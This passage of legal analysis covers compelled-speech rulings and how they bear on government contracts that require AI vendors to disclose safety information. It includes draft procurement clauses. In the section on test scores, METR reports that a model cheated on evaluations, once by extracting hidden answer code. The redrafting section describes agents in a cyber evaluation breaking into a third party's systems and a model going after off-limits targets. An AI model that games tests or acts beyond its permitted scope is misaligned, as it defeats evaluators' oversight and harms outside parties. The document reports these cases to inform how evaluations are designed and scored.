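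A unanimous panel found that X would probably win its First Amendment challenge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024) quotes Judge Milan Smith's main objection, that a company had to "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State". Even saying that it had no definition of hate speech would reveal X's position on whether platforms should define and police it. The panel therefore treated the reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

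Judge Smith distinguished these opinions from the terms of service, which he thought might be commercial speech. On appeal, X did not challenge the requirement to post its terms, so that part of AB 587 stayed in force. A law that makes a company publish a policy it already has is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one that makes it explain the policy in categories the state chose.

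In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a reporting requirement even though the reports were confidential. Another 2022 California law required online businesses to write reports identifying risks of "material detriment to children" from their data practices, and steps to reduce those risks. California argued that the First Amendment did not apply to reports that only officials would read. The court disagreed, holding that businesses would have to give opinions about what content might harm children and that the law effectively made them censors for the state.

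The court applied strict scrutiny there too and kept the reporting duty blocked. Litigation over the wider law has continued. Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Precedent Shades California's Internet Safety Injunction* (2026) describes a later injunction, which the state asked the Ninth Circuit to lift in January 2026.

### Oregon's drug-price reports

Oregon's law is a better comparison with a purchase because it requires manufacturers to disclose information about specific products, many of which the state buys. A manufacturer must report to a state agency when a drug costs at least $100 for a month's supply and its list price has risen by at least 10 percent in a year. The manufacturer must disclose the drug's price history, sales revenue, profit, manufacturing and marketing costs, and highest prices abroad, and explain what led to the increase.

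PhRMA, the drug industry's association, mainly challenged the last requirement, arguing that it made companies justify themselves on a controversial subject. A trial judge struck down the reporting requirement in 2024. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling by two votes to one in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025).

Judge Koh, writing for the majority, reasoned that the factors behind a price increase are historical facts. A manufacturer doesn't have to say whether the price is fair. The state's lawyers had said that a short answer such as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be enough, and the manufacturer could add any context it wanted. She contrasted this requirement with those in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*, in which companies had to give opinions on political questions that mattered well beyond any sale.

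The majority applied the *Central Hudson* test without deciding whether *Zauderer* was available. It accepted that buyers know much less than manufacturers about how drug prices are set, and found that Oregon had a substantial interest in reducing that gap. The trial judge had faulted Oregon for not showing that the law would lower prices. Koh replied that the state had to deliver only what it had promised, which was better-informed purchasers rather than lower prices.

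Oregon's case was stronger because its health authority spent more than $1.3 billion in 2022 on drugs for people in Medicaid and the state's children's health programme. But the law applied to manufacturers whether or not the state bought their drugs. An agency that asks only about the software it is buying would be requesting information more closely tied to its needs than Oregon was.

Koh also questioned whether courts should treat reports to the government like statements to the public. She thought strict scrutiny would be appropriate if a report made a company express a political or ideological view, but should not be the starting point for every reporting duty. Otherwise, judges might review a factual report filed with an agency more strictly than the same facts in a television advertisement. This part of the opinion would help a government buyer a good deal, but it doesn't bind later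 panels. Koh left the question open because Oregon won either way, and *X Corp.* might require the stricter starting point.

Judge Bea agreed that Oregon could demand basic market facts such as prices and revenue. He dissented on requirements that he thought exposed a company's pricing strategy, arguing that reasons for a price are not commercial speech. *X Corp.* partly supports his argument, since Smith had treated a platform's reasons for its policies differently from the policies. The Fifth Circuit's view in 2023 was closer to Koh's. It applied *Zauderer* to an SEC rule that made companies explain why they bought back their own shares. The court found other faults with the rule, but its decision suggests that it may accept requirements to give one's own reasons, even though it rejected Texas's book ratings.

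The parties also disputed confidentiality. Oregon must post most of the information, but it can't post trade secrets unless the public interest requires it. Manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, and Oregon had never published any information they claimed was a trade secret. The court rejected PhRMA's argument that the public-interest exception automatically took its members' property. If AI vendors claimed trade secrets as often, an agency could probably still collect a lot of information but might publish very little of it.

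PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, filed its own brief in March, according to the Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026). In June the justices asked the federal government for its views (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*), which suggests that at least some of them are interested. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists the petition as pending (*Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*).

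### California's climate reports

In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit drew distinctions among climate disclosure requirements. Business groups had challenged two California laws from 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state to report greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to report on their climate-related financial risks. The court estimated that SB 253 covers 1,971 companies and SB 261 covers 2,675, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

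Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines the three groups of emissions under SB 253. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its factories. Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in the supply chain, including those of suppliers and customers.

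The court voted two to one to let Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting go ahead. Judge Nguyen's majority opinion classified these figures as commercial speech because they are facts about the company's own operations that matter to investors. She compared them to product warnings in capital markets. The companies did not have to accept blame or endorse California's climate policy.

The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, again without deciding whether *Zauderer* could apply. It rejected the argument that the state should have produced its own estimates or limited the duty to public companies. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority relied on studies in which companies cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent after similar reporting became mandatory. Laws requiring disclosure of AI test results will probably lack such evidence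 for some time, because few governments have tried them.

The Scope 3 reporting requirement failed because such reporting depends on the conduct of independent third parties. The majority thought this conduct was too far removed from the company's own operations for the reporting to be commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) notes that nothing in the record showed that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. The distinction between a company's own operations and third parties' conduct is sensible but less clear than it sounds, since Scope 2 emissions also come from a third party, the power company.

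SB 261 fared worst in court. Under the state-backed reporting framework, a company is expected to consider possible climate scenarios, how well its strategy would work in them, and how it manages the risks. At the January hearing, one judge asked how a company could do this without making evaluative judgments, according to Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026). The state answered that a company can describe a business risk without endorsing a policy. The majority was not persuaded and held that the law probably compels subjective, forward-looking statements on a contested political issue.

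Judge Bennett, who was also on the *X Corp.* panel, would have blocked all of SB 253 as well. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) summarises his view that emissions figures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. His objection has some force, because investors might find almost anything useful, including a company's political donations. The majority limited this problem by requiring the disclosed facts to be about the company's own operations, but left some doubt about how useful those facts must be.

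The decision is preliminary. The trial court must still decide whether Scope 3 can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the reporting requirements left in place could be blocked too, although the statute has a clause meant to keep its other provisions in force if one is invalid. The deadline for requesting a rehearing was November 23, unless the court extended it.

### What the Ninth Circuit cases have in common

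The Ninth Circuit can uphold a disclosure law even if its subject is controversial. It has allowed required reports on drug prices and climate change, both of which are political issues. A law is more vulnerable when a company can't comply without taking a position in the controversy. A factory's emissions don't depend on its owner's views on climate policy, but a platform can't define hate speech without deciding what counts as hateful.

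Nor did confidentiality explain the results. The children's safety reports were confidential and failed, while Oregon publishes most of its drug-price data.

The line between facts and judgments is less clear than the court sometimes suggests. Companies often calculate emissions from fuel records and standard conversion factors instead of measuring them directly, so even Scope 1 figures depend on the method used. The majority still called them factual. By that reasoning, an AI test result should also count as factual if the developer reports how it ran the test. A forecast of whether the model will cause a catastrophe looks much more like the climate-risk report.

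The distinction between a company's own conduct and other people's could also matter for AI. A developer can report what its model did in a test, but it knows much less about what thousands of customers, or people who stole the model, might do with it. Requiring disclosures about what others might do with the model would resemble Scope 3 reporting, although a developer that monitors misuse of its own service would have some first-hand facts to report.

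### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The same questions are now before the Ninth Circuit in a case about AI developers. California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to companies that make generative AI available to people in the state. They must post a high-level summary of their training data online, including its sources, its size (which can be a range or estimate), and any copyrighted or personal material. The summary must also explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose and whether the developer used synthetic, or computer-generated, data. The law doesn't require companies to disclose the data itself or any safety tests.

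xAI sued on December 29, 2025. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company makes three main arguments. It says that AB 2013 compels speech and discriminates by viewpoint, that it destroys the value of trade secrets without compensation, and that its terms are unconstitutionally vague. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

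Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 on March 4, 2026. He started from strict scrutiny because the law requires statements to the public, but concluded that these statements were probably commercial speech, since the required summaries would help people compare AI models on the market. xAI had cited a legislative analysis to argue that the law's real purpose was to root out certain kinds of bias in training data. Bernal found that the cited passage quoted a supporter of the bill, not a legislator, and that AB 2013 does not require any information about bias.

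Bernal seemed inclined to accept that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial. He declined to use *Zauderer*, however, because the Supreme Court has applied it mainly to misleading advertising, and AB 2013 is further from that setting. He instead used *Central Hudson*, which required considering whether the law demands more than it needs to, and he thought it was too early to decide that. California therefore won at this stage without a ruling that the law is constitutional, and Bernal warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

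xAI appealed and told the Ninth Circuit in May that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The company wants strict scrutiny, which AB 2013 would struggle to survive. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also described transparency as an important governmental interest, Weld (2026) reports in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

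The state's consumer argument is stronger for businesses and public agencies than for individuals, few of whom choose a chatbot by reading about its training data. A company that plans to publish a model's output would want to know whether the developer trained it on copyrighted work, and a hospital might want to know whether the training data included personal data.

Outside groups supported that argument in several briefs:

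- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed with a coalition of 28 scholars and organisations, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). LASST and California both want the court to use the most lenient form of review.
- The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief arguing that large developers control most of what the public can learn about their systems, and that disclosure laws help people decide both as consumers and as citizens.
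- The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and several AI researchers argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic facts about its training data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) says that they pointed to benchmark contamination, which happens when test questions end up in the training data and inflate a model's score.

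A government buyer would rarely learn about contamination from AB 2013's high-level summaries, however. It would have to ask the developer how it checked.

CAIDP's page on the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), says that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, though CAIDP sides with California. The two companies' efforts make it harder for xAI to argue that no developer could write a summary without revealing its secrets, but they don't prove that smaller companies could comply easily.

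The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited the recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosures. Both rulings favour the state on factual reports about a company's own products or operations, which fairly describes most of what AB 2013 requires. The panel did not rule at the hearing, and judges' questions don't always predict the result.

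The court's reasoning may matter more to other laws than who wins. If the court required strict scrutiny for AI disclosures generally, it would endanger many disclosure requirements besides training-data summaries. A ruling for California under intermediate scrutiny would have a smaller effect, but developers could still demand that the state justify each item it asks for. Ben Rashkovich of LASST expected the courts to favour California, and a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined LASST's brief, thought xAI's chances were low.

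### State laws on frontier safety

Three states have gone further than AB 2013 by requiring transparency about the safety of frontier models. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that summarizes their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. Developers can redact trade secrets. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Transformer, a broad ruling for xAI could threaten the transparency measures in these two laws and in Illinois's SB 315.

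xAI's lawsuit challenges only AB 2013, so it can't directly invalidate any of the three. A developer that wanted to attack SB 53 would probably concentrate on the risk assessments, comparing them to the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit found too subjective. California could answer that SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and choose its own thresholds, so the company describes a policy it already has. That answer is strongest for the framework, which resembles the terms of service that X still had to post. It is weaker for an assessment of whether a model could contribute to mass casualties, because the state defines the harm and the developer has to judge how likely it is.

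If courts uphold these laws, government buyers will be able to read much of this material before they write a solicitation. Otherwise, an agency that wants it will have to ask vendors for it as part of a purchase.

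## How the rulings apply to four AI disclosure conditions

An agency that asks for safety information during a purchase has an advantage over a legislature, because a bid is a proposal to do business, and such proposals are central to commercial speech. A vendor's answers about the software it is offering therefore fit the category more easily than a summary on a developer's website. Judge Bernal had to rely on a wider definition for AB 2013. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes his reasoning that the Ninth Circuit accepts disclosures that inform people about "actual or potential" transactions.

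A purchasing condition is therefore less likely to face strict scrutiny, but it can still fail. The panel in *Book People* assumed that the book ratings were commercial speech and still ruled against Texas. The four requests again come from an agency that wants a coding assistant and worries about the model's hacking ability.

### Request A: existing test reports, in confidence

A court might not treat request A as compelled speech. The developer wrote the reports for its own purposes, and the agency is asking the kind of question that Judge Ho thought any customer may ask. But handing over a report communicates its contents, so a careful agency would prepare for a court to apply the First Amendment.

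The agency could first invoke the government-operations exception. *Full Value Advisors*, in which an investment manager had to report its holdings to a regulator, is the closest precedent because it involved a business's own information. The agency would also have to show that buying software is an essential government operation, a question the court left undecided in *Book People*.

If the exception didn't apply, the court would probably use the *Central Hudson* test. *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's drug-price case, supports that test for reports about specific products. Judge Koh left open whether strict scrutiny is the starting point for reports to the government, although Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you* reads her opinion as reserving strict scrutiny for political or ideological statements. Request A should pass either way, because a test report on a product for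 sale is commercial and rarely ideological.

The Supreme Court could still change this. In its petition, PhRMA (2026) objects that the Ninth Circuit treated Oregon's interest in correcting "information asymmetries" as enough on its own to sustain the law. If the justices agreed, a state could no longer defend a disclosure rule just by showing that sellers know more than buyers. An agency would lose less than a regulator because it would use the information to make a particular decision, such as whether to let the assistant work on its network. The justices have asked for the federal government's views, which they do in only about a dozen cases a term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*).

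A vendor's strongest objection would be that the request is too broad. A demand for "all safety testing" would cover drafts, researchers' speculation and work on other products, and developers might respond by writing less down. The agency can answer most of this objection by asking only for final reports on the model it is buying.

Some reports also come with restrictions. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the public report. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change the report's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. When requesting such a report, an agency could also ask OpenAI to consent to sharing the full findings.

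Resellers object that a contractor can't produce a supplier's proprietary information without access to it, a point also made in NetChoice's *Comments for the Record Cautioning the GSA Against Onerous AI Procurement Rules* (2026). NetChoice, the trade association that challenged California's children's safety law, also complained about trade secrets and vague definitions in GSA's March draft. It made no First Amendment argument, even though it promotes free expression and has won compelled-speech cases. This is weak evidence that the industry sees requests for existing documents mainly as a commercial problem.

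The government would very probably win a challenge to request A if the agency limited the request to the purchased model and kept the reports confidential.

### Request B: a named test and its score

Request B requires the vendor to run a test and report the score. Running the test is conduct, and a court following *FAIR* or *Waldrip* might treat the report, which is speech, as incidental to it. The vendor could reply that the agency wants the test run only to obtain the report.

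It could also argue that a score isn't a plain fact. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful test of that argument. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated.

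| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. A vendor could fairly refuse to certify that "the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours". It would have much less reason to refuse to report that METR's standard method gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40, because that statement is true even if the method is poor. *Sanchez*, the climate case, supports this view because the Ninth Circuit accepted calculated emissions figures as factual.

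The agency could still lose, as California did over acrylamide, if the statement it requires is misleading. A figure of "270 hours" without explanation would be misleading. The agency should choose the scoring method before the test, ask for the results under each reasonable treatment of cheating, and let the vendor comment. It should also record the prompts, since METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

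The vendor might argue that the agency could run the cyberattack test itself, but few agencies could do so. That kind of argument worked against the glyphosate warning but failed against the emissions reports.

If the government runs the test itself, the vendor doesn't have to say anything, so it has little basis for a compelled-speech claim. It may still complain that the process is unfair. NetChoice objects that a contractor that fails an undisclosed benchmark can't know which standard it missed or how to improve. Tillipman expects that vendors could use ordinary purchasing challenges to contest the visible terms of a solicitation, but not necessarily a classified benchmark behind them.

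Request B is probably lawful if the test is relevant to the purchase and the agency keeps the score confidential. This prediction is less certain than the one for request A because the vendor has to create a new statement.

### Ratings that developers have already given

Developers also rate their own models, and an agency may want those ratings. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety policy in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026. A model can reach that level either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

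OpenAI based the rating partly on test scores. Astra got 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. The company worried that those flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 more recent ones. When experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it also found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. But the scores don't determine how many such successes count as "many" systems. OpenAI's view also changed as it gathered evidence. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had said only that it could not rule out critical capabilities.

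Anthropic's ratings for chemical and biological weapons are also judgments. Its CB-1 level covers help with known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", but not CB-2 capabilities. The word "treat" suggests that Anthropic decided to take precautions, not that it found the model could give this help. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach its higher thresholds for these weapons either.

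Anthropic concluded that the more capable Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, found that Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on tests run by people, in which the model failed to provide the strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated guidance that a weapons team would need.

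Two corrections to the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 show how a rating differs from a test result. Anthropic (2026) changed the alignment risk rating in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. It also corrected its description of how it had graded a benchmark. An auditor could check the second correction against records of the test runs, but could check the first only against another statement of Anthropic's opinion.

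Even so, asking for an existing rating is legally close to request A. "OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1" is a fact about OpenAI that would be true even if the rating were wrong. The company chose the scale and reached the judgment without any government demand. *X Corp.* similarly distinguished a platform's existing terms of service from a report in the state's categories.

If the agency instead asks OpenAI to rate Astra on the agency's own scale, OpenAI has to form a new opinion and express it in the agency's categories, because it can't just translate its existing rating. That rating, "Critical", describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, but OpenAI also says that its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. On a scale that rated the finished product with its safeguards on, the company might reasonably choose "moderate". Anthropic would have a different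 problem if a form asked whether Opus 5 *has* a weapons capability, because answering would turn its precaution into an assertion and could create liability under the False Claims Act.

An agency that accepts developers' own ratings cannot easily compare them. One company's "Critical" and another's CB-1 cover different dangers, and even two cyber ratings may use different thresholds.

### Request C: a rating on the agency's scale

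Request C compels an opinion, so *Book People* is the nearest precedent. Like the booksellers, an AI vendor would have to weigh several factors and reach a judgment. Keeping the rating confidential would help the government's case, but confidentiality did not prevent rulings against the children's safety reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta* or the pledge in *Alliance for Open Society*.

Volokh's example of the software upgrade gives the government a good reply, since officials routinely ask bidders for opinions. A developer that rated one product confidentially would also be freer than the health groups were, because it could still argue in public that the scale is useless.

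The government could also cite a recent Second Circuit ruling on Medicare drug prices to support the argument that a vendor can simply decline the sale. Drugmaker Boehringer Ingelheim argued that the price negotiation programme required companies to give up constitutional rights, including free speech, to participate. It lost, and on May 18, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Boehringer Ingelheim Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. HHS*. The Chamber, which supported the appeal, called the negotiations "illusory" because companies that refuse face crippling penalties. The case differs from AI disclosure conditions because the programme sets prices rather than asking for risk ratings, and the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the appeal doesn't endorse the ruling.

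An agency could make request C legally safer by removing most of the judgment it requires. Willett contrasted the book ratings with a "ministerial" task, which the law defines so precisely that it leaves no discretion. An AI vendor that puts any score above 10 out of 40 in the top band is performing a nearly ministerial task. The agency should still choose the label carefully because, after the conflict-minerals ruling, "Band 3" would be easier to defend than "high risk".

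The outcome for request C is the hardest of the four to predict if its scale is open-ended. The request is easier to defend as a question in one purchase than as a term in every federal contract, which would look more like regulation. Giving bidders extra credit for providing a rating, instead of rejecting those that refuse, would reduce the pressure on them. It probably wouldn't remove the constitutional problem, because a vendor could still lose the sale for not providing one.

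### Request D: a published rating with corrections

Request D closely resembles the Texas law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that Judge Bernal distinguished a duty to inform the public directly from a duty to report to the government. In the Ninth Circuit, a duty to inform the public generally gets strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. A court that considered the rating commercial would still be unlikely to find it "purely factual", as *Zauderer* requires. Under *Central Hudson*, the agency would have to explain why it couldn't publish its own rating, and it's hard to think of a good reason.

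AEI's *Forcing businesses to rate their own speech* argues more broadly against such laws. It quotes Justice Alito's view that "measures compelling speech are at least as threatening" as those that forbid speech, and agrees with the *Book People* panel that *Zauderer* doesn't make such rating requirements constitutional.

The government's best response is that software differs from books. Booksellers had to judge other people's expression, whereas an AI vendor would describe hazards in its own product, as manufacturers often do. This argument might persuade a judge who already doubted *Book People*, but as Volokh noted, the panel's reasoning isn't limited to books.

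The duty to adopt corrections is almost indefensible, because an agency that disagrees with a vendor can say so in its own name. Without that duty, a requirement to publish a self-rating would have a somewhat better chance in court but would probably still lose. Request D as a whole would very probably fail in most courts unless the Fifth Circuit's pending decision, or a later Supreme Court ruling, gives government customers much more freedom.

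### Where the circuit matters

A developer may have some choice of court. Anthropic, for example, challenged its supply-chain designations in both California and Washington, D.C. The choice would matter least for requests A and D and most for request C.

| Federal appeals court | Precedents closest to the requests | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Book People*; *Arnold*, on sex-offender registration | Safe for A and probably B; C and D fail unless the pending appeal changes the law |
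| Ninth Circuit | *Stolfi*, *Sanchez*, *NetChoice v. Bonta* | Safe for A and probably B; C is vulnerable if the scale asks for forecasts of harm; D probably fails |
| D.C. Circuit | *Full Value Advisors*; the conflict-minerals case | Strong support for A; loaded labels are a risk in C and D |
| Eighth Circuit | *Sindel*, on tax forms; *Waldrip* | Strong support for confidential facts in A and B; little guidance on C |

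Request C asks for a risk rating, which requires a judgment about what might happen, while the Arkansas certification in *Waldrip* concerned the company's own commercial conduct, which it could verify. That difference weakens an agency's argument in the Eighth Circuit that request C is just another certification to a buyer.

### Redrafting a clause

Suppose an agency begins with this clause:

> The Contractor shall rate every AI model it develops as low, moderate or high risk and publish each rating under its own name. If the Agency issues a corrected rating, the Contractor shall adopt it within 30 days.

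The clause has the same problems as request D and some others. It covers models the agency isn't buying. It also doesn't specify whether "risk" means hacking, weapons or something else, or whether the vendor should take the safeguards into account.

Sokhansanj and Arnold offer legislators three pieces of drafting advice that also suit a contract. They recommend asking for facts rather than judgments and connecting disclosures to AI products and how companies develop them or people use them. They also advise against making businesses adopt the government's framing of contested issues. The draft goes against all three. Their advice concerns public disclosure laws, so a purchasing official has a further option, which is to keep the answers confidential:

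> The Contractor shall submit to the Contracting Officer, in confidence, a rating of low, moderate or high risk for every AI model it develops.

This version also drops the corrections, since the agency can record any disagreement in its own file. The risk that readers will mistake the agency's view for the vendor's is gone. But other buyers no longer benefit from the rating, and outside researchers can't point out that it looks implausible. The vendor still has to give an opinion on every model, so the agency next limits the clause to its purchase:

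> The Contractor shall submit to the Contracting Officer, in confidence, a risk rating of low, moderate or high for the model it will supply and for any planned replacement.

The link to the agency's needs is now much clearer, but the agency may miss warning signs from the vendor's other models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, so an agency buying Astra would not learn about the incident from this clause. In later tests that simulated the evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went after off-limits targets 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. Those results are reassuring about Astra, but they suggest that a buyer can learn something from a company's earlier models.

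The third change replaces the rating with test results and moves the request into the solicitation, so that the agency has the answers while it is choosing a vendor. "Offeror" is the standard purchasing term for a bidder.

> The Offeror shall submit, in confidence, the results of the cyberattack test named in Attachment 1 for the model it will supply. It shall use the model version, tools, number of attempts and safeguard settings listed there. It shall report three sets of results, with detected cheating counted as failure, as success, and excluded. It may attach comments.

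The clause now resembles request B, but the agency loses the developer's overall judgment. That loss matters because a model can do badly on a named test and still be dangerous in ways the test doesn't cover. Experts found much of the evidence for Astra's "Critical" rating by attacking real software, and once Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, the test couldn't distinguish it from a stronger model. The agency can recover some of the developer's judgment by also asking for existing reports on the model and any rating the developer has already given it.

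The last change lets the agency give its own opinion:

> The Offeror shall also submit, in confidence, its existing cyber test reports on the model and any cyber risk rating it has already given the model on its own scale. The Agency may rate the model on the Agency's scale. If the Agency publishes its rating, it shall identify the rating as its own and include any response from the Offeror.

If the agency publishes its own rating, the public again gets a rating and the vendor doesn't have to state an opinion. But without the vendor's signature, the agency loses the chance to sue the vendor for signing a rating the vendor didn't believe. Confidentiality rules may also keep the agency from publishing the evidence for its rating. A vendor could still sue if officials gave it a bad rating to punish it for criticising them.

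The agency would also need people who can rate a model competently. Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common testing method and that the government accredit outside assessors to apply it, with the NSA contributing classified threat details in a confidential annex. A published method would also let vendors see how an agency reached its rating, which they can't do with the current classified benchmark. CAISI's weaker position since the summer makes the proposal harder to carry out.

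### Questions about ideological bias

Questions about bias carry an added risk because courts are especially suspicious of rules that favour one viewpoint over another. A vendor could challenge even a factual question if officials seem to be using it to target one side, as the judge thought Los Angeles was doing when it asked contractors about the NRA.

An agency could ask for the results of a test that compares how often the model refuses to answer matched questions about two political parties. The result is a number about the product, and the test works the same way with the parties swapped. This request should do about as well in court as request B. The vendor has a much stronger case if the agency tests only for bias towards the left or asks the vendor whether its model is "woke". The title of President Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, could help the vendor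 argue that even a neutrally worded form has a partisan purpose.

Sokhansanj and Arnold think requirements to assess possible bias are harder to defend than requirements to disclose facts about training data, because assessing bias calls for interpretation. Judge Bernal's ruling gives some support to that view, since he noted that nothing in AB 2013 suggested an effort to steer what models produce. The "unbiased AI" rules are meant to do that, so the government couldn't defend them in the same way.

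The government could defend conditions on a model's output as a buyer choosing its own words. If an agency uses a model to draft letters to the public, the letters are the agency's speech, and *Rust* supports the agency's control over a message it pays for. That argument covers only the version the agency uses. If a vendor could comply only by retraining the model it sells to everyone, the condition would also affect what private customers get, and the vendor could compare the condition to the pledge in *Alliance for Open Society*. A separate system prompt for the government's version would avoid much of this problem.

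A general certification of neutrality is riskier than a test. The Energy Department, for example, warns that breaking its "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles" clause may lead to contract termination. A vendor that promises a "truth-seeking" model can't be sure how a later official will read the term. That uncertainty is also the main complaint about the diversity certifications.

Officials might also use the answers for other purposes. Tillipman describes a June 2026 national security memorandum that directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. If an agency cancelled a vendor's contract because of political views revealed in its answers about bias, the vendor could bring a retaliation claim like Umbehr's.

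For most purchases, an agency could run the matched questions itself and ask the vendor only for its system prompt. The prompt is an existing document, so asking for it is a form of request A. It would show any standing instructions the developer wrote about politics but not a slant the model acquired in training, so the agency would still need to run the matched questions.
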